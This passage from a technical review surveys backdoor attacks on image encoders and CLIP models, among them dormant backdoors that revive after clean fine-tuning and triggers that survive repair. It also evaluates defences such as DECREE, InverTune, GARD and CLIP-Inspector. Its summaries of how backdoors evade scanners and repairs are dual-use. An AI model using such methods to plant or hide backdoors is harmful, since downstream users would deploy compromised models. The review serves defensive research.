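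They then searched for alternative triggers, which are small changes, each made for a single image, that raise the target's score and move the features along $d$. On CIFAR-10, two repairs that use no trigger almost stopped the planted triggers from working, but not the alternatives. After NAD, which here used a clean network as the teacher, the planted triggers had an ASR of 8 to 10% and new alternatives 63 to 85%. After BAN, which fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons, the ASRs were 9 to 21% and 74 to 87%. Unlearning the planted trigger directly also reduced its ASR to near chance for three of the four attacks, while alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

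Unlearning the alternative triggers did not help. For three of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, an alternative trigger still had an ASR above 95% after the network had trained on it with correct labels. This ASR is for the alternative trigger, not the planted one, although the paper's discussion does not clearly distinguish them.

Adversarial examples, which are images with small, tailored changes, can fool almost any image classifier, backdoored or not. Abad and colleagues report that the planted triggers do nothing on clean networks, but they do not report searching for alternative triggers on clean networks. Without that comparison, a success rate of 80% could reflect a surviving backdoor or ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples.

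Their own figures point at least partly to the ordinary weakness. They also ran a standard adversarial attack, which aims at the target class and ignores $d$, on the unrepaired networks. Its success rates nearly match those of the alternative triggers after unlearning:

| Dataset | Measurement | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard attack, no repair | 98.2% | 97.0% | 99.1% | 22.3% |
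| CIFAR-10 | Alternative trigger, after unlearning it | 97.7% | 95.7% | 99.3% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard attack, no repair | 75.2% | 72.9% | 83.1% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Alternative trigger, after unlearning it | 73.4% | 74.0% | 83.5% | 15.9% |
| TinyImageNet | Standard attack, no repair | 34.5% | 91.5% | 50.6% | 10.7% |
| TinyImageNet | Alternative trigger, after unlearning it | 36.5% | 89.8% | 53.2% | 10.9% |

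*ResNet-18 classifiers with the same limit on the size of the change, from Abad and colleagues; BadNets plants a patch and Blend a faint picture.*

Unlearning the alternatives evidently changed very little, and the guidance along $d$ added little to a standard attack at this size. Abad and colleagues reply that their triggers use the backdoor because they align with $d$. But $d$ points from clean images in general towards images that the network assigns to the target class, so an ordinary adversarial example for that class would move the same way. Another of their results is also evidence against an easy route to the region. When they let an attack change the label to any other class, the backdoor's target was among the classes it reached least often.

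*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different attack. With full access to a repaired classifier, the attack found small changes that brought the ASR back close to that of the unrepaired network. The paper also reports attacks on repaired CLIP models, so the problem extends beyond classifiers trained on labels.

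Only part of the argument carries over to encoders. In a classifier, the region has an effect only if the features can move along $d$ and the final layer responds to that movement by choosing the target class. A repaired encoder comes without a final layer, so the next user trains one on clean images. That layer responds to $d$ only if $d$ also helps to recognise a real class. This is likely for CTRL, since the attack mixes the trigger with genuine features of the target class. For BadEncoder, it depends on whether the dense region still lies near some class after the repair.

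The other part applies directly to SSL-Cleanse, because its loss covers only the triggers that the defender stamps on images. A fair test would search for alternative triggers on repaired encoders and on encoders that never had a backdoor, with the same limit on how much a trigger can change an image. If the triggers had the same success rate on both, the repair would have removed everything specific to the backdoor.

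Alternative triggers are also less dangerous in practice. A planted patch can be a sticker that works on every image, but an attacker must compute each alternative trigger separately, with access to the network's weights. Someone with that access could fool most clean networks as well. Abad and colleagues leave open whether one alternative trigger can work across many images or networks. If it can, the threat would be much closer to an ordinary backdoor.

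### Backdoors that wake after clean fine-tuning

Many users fine-tune a downloaded encoder on their own task instead of freezing it. This usually weakens a backdoor, because the new training overwrites part of what the attacker put in. But in *Poison-then-Hide*, by Jin and colleagues, the attacker plants a backdoor and suppresses it before releasing the encoder, in a way that lets ordinary fine-tuning on clean images restore it.

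Most of their defence tests used a ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet weights, which were trained on labelled images. The victim fine-tuned the whole network to sort satellite photographs into 45 classes, and the attacker's target class was "parking lot". The ASR rose from 0.01% on release to 87% after clean fine-tuning, with an accuracy of 93%. Four earlier attacks of the same kind ended with ASRs between 2% and 22%.

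Jin and colleagues ran DECREE on five encoders before fine-tuning and five after, and it flagged none of them. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the fine-tuned networks, but the true target was not among the five classes it ranked most suspicious. Five encoders are too few to estimate DECREE's detection rate precisely, since even if it caught 45% of such encoders, it would miss five in a row about one time in twenty.

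The backdoor was hard for DECREE to detect because it was inactive on release and its trigger is a faint change to the whole image. The type of trigger is probably enough to explain the failure, because DECREE also missed the backdoor in the fine-tuned networks, where it was active.

The repairs lasted only partly:

| Defence | When the defender applies it | ASR right after the defence | ASR after further clean fine-tuning |
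|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.01% | 87.1% |
| Fine-pruning | On release | 0.2% | 60.5% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | On release | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | On release | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Fine-pruning | After fine-tuning | 20.1% | 47.6% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | After fine-tuning | 2.9% | 25.1% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | After fine-tuning | 0.3% | 6.7% |

*Averages over five runs, from Jin and colleagues; the first row gives the ASR on release and after the victim's fine-tuning.*

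MIMIC, the distillation method, brought the ASR below 4% in every case. This result is uninformative for the encoders treated on release, because their ASR was already 0.01%. The last column is more useful. MIMIC helped a good deal there, since the ASR would have been 87% without it, but in its worst case almost half the triggered images still reached the target class. The estimate for that case is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 73%.

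The best results require a clean reference encoder, but a defender who has one for the same job could use it instead of the suspect one. A more realistic version uses a pruned copy of the suspect encoder as the reference, and it left two to four times as much of the backdoor as the version with a clean reference.

The very low ASRs right after MIMIC are also suspect. Jin and colleagues count all test images, and about one in 45 really shows a parking lot, so a classifier that works properly should have an ASR near 2.2%. A classifier at 0.3% no longer recognises most of the real parking lots once they carry the trigger, which suggests that the network was not working properly until the next round of fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues give no accuracy figures for this test.

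Fine-pruning the fine-tuned network reduced its accuracy from 93% to 62%. The ASR was then 20%, so a defender who stopped measuring at this point would have believed that the backdoor was mostly gone. Further training restored the accuracy to 92% but also raised the ASR to 48%.

Of the methods in these tests, MARTINI is the most similar to SSL-Cleanse. It reconstructs triggered images and trains the network on them with correct labels. With MARTINI, the ASR went from 99.5% to 99.9% and accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. After clean fine-tuning, the ASR was 81.5%. The starting figures come from the encoder before the attacker suppresses the backdoor, so MARTINI appears to have failed against an active backdoor, which is an easier case than a dormant one.

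DeDe, the filter that checks each image against a reconstruction of it, appeared to do better only because it rejected most images, clean or triggered. It reduced the ASR on the fine-tuned networks from 87% to 18%, but it also rejected 79% of clean images, and 96% of the triggered images it accepted still reached the target class. These figures imply that it accepted about 18% of triggered images and 21% of clean ones, which is close to rejecting at random. The one clear success was CLIP-Inspector, a defence made for image-text encoders.

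SSL-Cleanse was not among the seven defences, and its design gives little reason to expect it to work here. If the attacker has suppressed the trigger's effect in the released encoder, the search for a trigger may find nothing. Even with the true trigger, the unlearning loss would already be near its minimum if stamped and unstamped images had similar representations. However, the attacker only has to suppress the target's score, so the representations may still differ in ways that a search could use. A defender could also repair the encoder after fine-tuning, but this might fail as DECREE did at that stage.

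The removal results for SSL-Cleanse on ordinary backdoors give the ASR straight after the repair, so they don't show whether it would rise again if a user fine-tuned the repaired encoder. The rebound after fine-pruning makes this worth measuring, although Jin and colleagues designed their backdoor to survive such fine-tuning and an ordinary one might not.

The attack also works on DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. Its ASR after fine-tuning was 72% on microscope images of tissue and 56% on a second set of satellite photographs. A stricter count, which includes only images of other classes whose label the trigger changes to the target, gave about 40% for both. In a single run on house numbers, the ASR reached 55% even though the victim trained only 2.5% of the network's weights.

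The attacker's main limitation is having to guess the victim's task. To plant the backdoor, the attacker needs some images from the same kind of task, including the target class. The guess doesn't have to be exact. An attacker with one collection of satellite photographs reached an ASR of 94% against a ResNet-50 that the victim fine-tuned on a different collection. But when the attacker prepared for house numbers, the stricter success rate fell from 45% on house numbers to 0.04% on handwritten digits, although both tasks have the same ten classes and the classifier read 99.4% of the handwritten digits correctly. A backdoor in a general-purpose encoder is therefore a threat mainly to users in the fields that the attacker prepared for.

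## Experiments on image-text encoders

CLIP consists of an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$. Training gives a picture and its caption similar representations and pushes mismatched pairs apart, with much the same loss as SimCLR. A user can then classify images without training a classifier, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption $t_c$ for each class $c$, such as "a photo of a truck", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image:

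$$\hat c(x) = \arg\max_c\; \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_c)\big)$$

Captions also make it easier to search for a trigger. SSL-Cleanse has to guess possible targets from clusters of images, but a text encoder supplies a target for any class the defender can name. The search can minimise

$$-\,\underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \cos\big(f(x'),\, g(t_c)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

where $x'$ is the stamped image and $m$ the mask. The defender doesn't need to estimate the number of clusters, and can check immediately how many stamped images the model assigns to $c$.

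A search for the trigger may also work better when it aims at a caption rather than a cluster of images. *InverTune* examines BadCLIP, an attack whose patch the attacker optimises to resemble the target class in both images and text. In a two-dimensional plot, images with the patch formed a group separate from real pictures of the target class, although they were closer to the target's caption than to their own captions. A search aimed at a cluster of real pictures could therefore miss this backdoor.

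The drawback is that the list of possible targets has no natural end, since an attacker can choose any phrase.

### DECREE on CLIP

DECREE needs no target, so it runs unchanged on CLIP's image encoder. Feng and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50 versions of CLIP with two kinds of backdoor, one tied to a target image and the other to captions that name the target class. It detected all 36 encoders with an image target and 33 of the 36 with a caption target, and flagged none of the 24 clean encoders. All three misses were among the 12 encoders with captions targeting the digit "one". Accuracy in that setting, which also counts clean encoders, was 87.5%, compared with 100% in the other five CLIP settings.

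Feng and colleagues explain that a caption attack has several targets, such as "a picture of truck" and "a nice photo of truck", so the triggered images are less concentrated. This can't fully explain the result, because the attacks on "truck" and "priority" (a road sign) also used several captions and DECREE caught all 24 of those encoders. The word "one" may be a vaguer target. A slightly higher threshold would have separated the backdoored encoders from the clean ones, but the defender would have to know that the attacker had used captions.

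Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, ran DECREE on two vision transformers from the CLIP family:

| Encoder | ViT-B/32 (smaller) | ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.147 | 0.301 |
| Random patch (BadNets) | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Noise over the whole image (Blended) | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 0.092 | 0.044 |

*Relative size of the reconstructed trigger, from Abdelraheem and colleagues; below 0.1 indicates a backdoor.*

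DECREE found whole-image triggers in these encoders, although it missed CTRL's in image-only encoders. The backdoors were strong, with attack success rates (ASRs) of 84% to nearly 100%, which probably made them easier to detect. But on the smaller model, the warp trigger was only just below the detection threshold, and the clean encoder was not far above it. DECREE did not detect BadCLIP, even though that attack uses a patch trigger.

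### Fine-tuning defences and InverTune

The older way to repair CLIP is to fine-tune it on clean image-caption pairs. CleanCLIP, from 2023, adds a second loss to weaken the link between the trigger and the target caption. This loss pulls together two versions of the same image, and two versions of the same caption, without comparing images with text. CleanerCLIP and PAR are later variations on clean fine-tuning.

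InverTune reconstructs the trigger instead. It works in three steps:

1. Find the target. The defender computes one small change that misleads the model on most images, called a universal adversarial perturbation, and looks for the class whose share of the predictions rises most. In a backdoored model, this change tends to push images towards the attacker's target. In one test, with "mushroom" as the target, its share rose by 97 percentage points and that of the runner-up, "agaric", by 2.
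2. Reconstruct the trigger. The search optimises a mask and pattern to bring stamped images close to the target's caption. Three further terms keep the mask small, the stamped image visually similar to the original, and its representation from moving further than necessary.
3. Tune the affected neurons. The defender finds the layers and groups of neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger, then trains only those to respond alike with and without it.

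The loss in the last step is

$$\sum_{i} \|a_i(x) - a_i(x')\|^2 + \beta\,\big\|\cos(f'(x), g(t)) - \cos(f(x), g(t))\big\|^2$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of a selected neuron, $f'$ the encoder under repair and $f$ a frozen copy of the suspect encoder. The second term preserves the match between clean images and text, much as the frozen reference preserves representations in SSL-Cleanse. Without it, accuracy fell to 0.12%.

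The main experiment planted six kinds of backdoor in a ResNet-50 CLIP model and measured zero-shot classification on ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR, average of six attacks | ASR, BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 90.2% | 98.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.6% | 52.9% | 86.0% |
| CleanCLIP | 52.6% | 33.2% | 75.2% |
| CleanerCLIP | 52.0% | 9.6% | 21.2% |
| PAR | 53.1% | 8.9% | 17.8% |
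| InverTune | 55.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

*Averages calculated from the results in InverTune.*

InverTune used 50,000 ImageNet images, while the other methods used 500,000 captioned images from the web. Its data therefore resembled the test set more closely, which may explain some of its advantage in accuracy. The repair lowered accuracy more on vision transformers, by about 6 to 7 points with BadCLIP.

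Reconstructing the trigger was essential to the result. When the defender skipped this second step and tuned the neurons with the universal perturbation instead, the average ASR was 53%. The defender can identify the target class from the perturbation, but it evidently activates the backdoor differently from the real trigger. The reconstructed triggers were good but imperfect substitutes, and sent 76% to 91% of images to the target class.

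### A rival group's test of InverTune

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, repeated the comparison and added BadVision, an attack with a faint, optimised change to the whole image.

| Attack | Original paper, ResNet-50 | Retest, ResNet-50 | Retest, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.02% | 5.61% | 6.10% |
| Blended | 0.14% | 0.08% | 1.98% |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 0.28% | 4.86% | 9.91% |
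| BadEncoder | 1.02% | 1.04% | 0.49% |
| BadCLIP | 0.49% | 6.06% | 4.70% |
| BadVision | – | 33.45% | 55.70% |

*ASR after InverTune, from InverTune and from Wang, Cai and colleagues.*

If a clean classifier's mistakes were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, it would put only about 0.04% of other images in the target class. An ASR of 5% therefore means that a small part of the backdoor remains. The defense clearly fails against BadVision.

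To find out why removal failed, Wang, Cai and colleagues took a BadCLIP model with "banana" as its target and replaced the patch with an optimised whole-image trigger. InverTune's first step correctly identified "banana" as the target with the patch, but chose "screen" with the whole-image trigger. They attribute the failed removal to this mistake, and argue that the first step misses a backdoor spread over the image because it uses a perturbation confined to a patch. But Blended and SIG triggers also cover the whole image, and InverTune mostly removed those backdoors, so the failure seems to depend on how the attacker optimises the trigger as well as on how much of the image it covers.

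Their retest also shows that reconstruction reduces the amount of data needed. When every method had the same 20,000 ImageNet images, BadNets' attack success rate was 99.8% after CleanCLIP, compared with 31.5% when CleanCLIP had 500,000 captioned images. After InverTune, the rate hardly changed, from 6.1% to 7.9%.

GARD, the paper's own method, works without either the target or the trigger. At each training step it searches for a faint whole-image change and a patch that move an image's representation as far as possible, then trains the encoder to move it back. The ASR fell below 1% for all six attacks on both architectures, while accuracy fell by an average of 1.0 point on ViT-B/32 and 3.3 points on ResNet-50. GARD needs a reasonable amount of data, since BadVision's ASR stayed at 88% with only 1,000 images.

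### CLIP-Inspector

Many users adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, which leaves both encoders frozen and trains a small network to adjust the text prompt for each image. An attacker who does this tuning for a client can plant a backdoor in the small network. The trigger barely changes the image's representation but changes the prompt enough to make CLIP predict the target class. Scanning the image encoder doesn't reveal the backdoor because the encoder is clean.

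Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, therefore search for triggers in the complete classifier. For each candidate class $c$ they look for one faint change $\delta$ to add to every image:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255}\; -\,\underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\Big[\,l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{k\neq c}\, l_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $l_k$ is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class $k$. The limit allows each colour value to change by at most 4 steps out of 255. The loss rewards a lead over the strongest competing class.

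CLIP-Inspector fixes the size of the reconstructed triggers and compares how well they work, whereas Neural Cleanse and DECREE require every trigger to work and compare their sizes. This suits faint whole-image triggers, for which mask size is a poor guide. CLIP-Inspector gives each class a score that rises with the trigger's success rate and falls with the average loss during the search. It flags the model as backdoored if one class's score stands out.

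The search uses 1,000 unlabelled images that show none of the candidate classes, which works because the attacker's trigger is universal. With only 100 images, the average success rate of the trigger for the true target dropped from 95% to 60%.

CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly. It flagged 38 of the 40 backdoored models, identifying the correct target class for 37 of them, and wrongly flagged one of the 10 clean models. With only 10 clean models, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to over 40%. All three errors were on datasets where CLIP itself does poorly, such as those of aircraft types and textures. Neural Cleanse, adapted to the same models, separated clean from backdoored ones no better than chance.

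The defender must supply the candidate classes, and in these tests the list always included the attacker's target. Scanning 50 classes took just under an hour on one GPU, so scanning all 1,000 ImageNet classes could take most of a day.

Jindal and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger. This lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 64%. They report that CLIP-Inspector still found 8 of 10 backdoors. They did not count one dataset because the reconstructed trigger worked on fewer than half the images, but the same is true of a second dataset, so applying the rule consistently would lower the count to 7.

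To repair a flagged model, the defender stamps the reconstructed trigger on clean images and fine-tunes the small network with their correct labels. The experiment includes the control that was missing from the removal tests of SSL-Cleanse:

| What the defender adds to the training images | Clean accuracy after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.4% | 64.6% |
| A random change | 81.0% | 52.7% |
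| The trigger reconstructed for a wrong class | 80.3% | 47.0% |
| The trigger reconstructed for the flagged class | 80.8% | 6.1% |

*Averages from Jindal and colleagues; before the repair, accuracy was 80.6% and ASR 84.4%.*

The same kind of fine-tuning was far more effective with the right trigger, so most of the removal must come from reconstructing the trigger. The result for a wrong class also shows how damaging a detection error would be.

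The test of CLIP-Inspector in *Poison-then-Hide* is useful because Jin and colleagues wanted their dormant backdoor to survive. They adapted CLIP-Inspector to their setting, and it flagged all five of their backdoored CLIP models. Its repair reduced the ASR to 2.15% and left clean accuracy at 95.07%. CLIP-Inspector may have been tested on an easier case than most of the defences that failed in the study, because those were tested on a ResNet-50 and CLIP was harder to backdoor. When the attacker and victim used different collections of satellite photographs, the ASR was 61% on CLIP and 94% on ResNet-50.

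### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Abdelraheem and colleagues remove a backdoor by arithmetic on the model's weights. They fine-tune the suspect model, with weights $\theta_b$, on triggered images paired with the attacker's target, which strengthens the backdoor and gives new weights $\theta_{b+t}$. They then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{clean}} = \theta_b - \alpha\,(\theta_{b+t} - \theta_b)$$

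If a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.53 during this fine-tuning and $\alpha = 2$, its repaired value is 0.44. The defender chooses $\alpha$ by checking accuracy and ASR on a small validation set. The method assumes that the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities lie in largely separate directions in weight space, so that subtracting the backdoor leaves those abilities mostly intact. The paper's measurements support this assumption for CLIP.

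They ran the method with the true trigger and with one that DECREE had reconstructed. With the reconstructed trigger, they also had to infer the target by checking which ImageNet class the model assigned to stamped images.

| Model and attack | Accuracy before | True trigger: accuracy | True trigger: ASR | Reconstructed: accuracy | Reconstructed: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, BadNets | 61.7% | 59.3% | 0.38% | 60.3% | 0.33% |
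| ViT-B/32, Blended | 61.4% | 60.5% | 0.09% | 55.6% | 0.90% |
| ViT-B/32, WaNet | 61.3% | 60.1% | 0.05% | 56.9% | 0.64% |
| ViT-L/14, BadNets | 74.9% | 74.2% | 0.14% | 74.3% | 15.28% |
| ViT-L/14, Blended | 74.8% | 74.3% | 0.19% | 73.7% | 1.20% |
| ViT-L/14, WaNet | 74.8% | 74.1% | 0.19% | 74.4% | 0.00% |
| ViT-L/14, BadCLIP | 74.8% | 72.7% | 0.14% | – | – |

*From Abdelraheem and colleagues.*

On the smaller model, imperfect reconstruction lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 points and barely affected ASR. On the larger model, it did not change accuracy, but the BadNets attack still succeeded 15% of the time. The stopping rule probably explains this difference. With a reconstructed trigger, the defender keeps increasing $\alpha$ for a while after that trigger stops working, as long as accuracy stays above a limit. The limit was 90% of the original accuracy for the smaller model and 98%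 for the larger one, so the defender could sacrifice less accuracy to remove the backdoor from the larger model.

Failure to recover the trigger matters most for BadCLIP (last row). With the true trigger, the method reduced the attack's ASR from 99.97% to 0.14%, but DECREE produced no usable trigger for it. CleanCLIP, which needs no trigger, left the ASR at 73.6%.

The effect of a poor reconstruction also depends on the unlearning method. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on triggered examples, brought Blended on the smaller model down to 0.01% with the true trigger but only to 76.4% with the reconstructed one. Weight arithmetic brought it down to 0.90% with the same reconstruction. This suggests that some poor removal results blamed on DECREE's triggers, such as those in the MIMIC comparison, could be partly due to the training that followed.

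### What carries over to image-only encoders

InverTune's trigger search needs a text encoder because its target is a caption. CLIP-Inspector needs a list of classes and a score for each, which an ordinary downstream classifier can also provide. Judging by the name of the published weights, the CLIP models in *Poison-then-Hide* appear to be classifiers of this kind, consisting of CLIP's image encoder after further training on ImageNet labels, without the text encoder. CLIP-Inspector could therefore probably scan a classifier built on a SimCLR or BYOL encoder, but only once the defender knows the task, so it would not help someone who has to approve the encoder before anyone has built a classifier on it.

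GARD's search and the losses that undo its changes use only image representations. Its remaining loss needs captions, but a defender could replace it with one that keeps clean representations near those of a frozen copy of the encoder, as SSL-Cleanse does. Wang, Cai and colleagues tested GARD only on CLIP.

Abdelraheem and colleagues applied weight arithmetic to a vision transformer that was pre-trained with DINO on images alone and backdoored during training on CIFAR-100. The attack success rate fell from about 99% to at most 0.11% for all three attacks, and accuracy fell by about 5 points in the Blended and WaNet tests. However, the researchers used the true trigger and a labelled target class. A defender with a reconstructed trigger and no labels would need another target for fine-tuning, perhaps the centre of the cluster that SSL-Cleanse flags.
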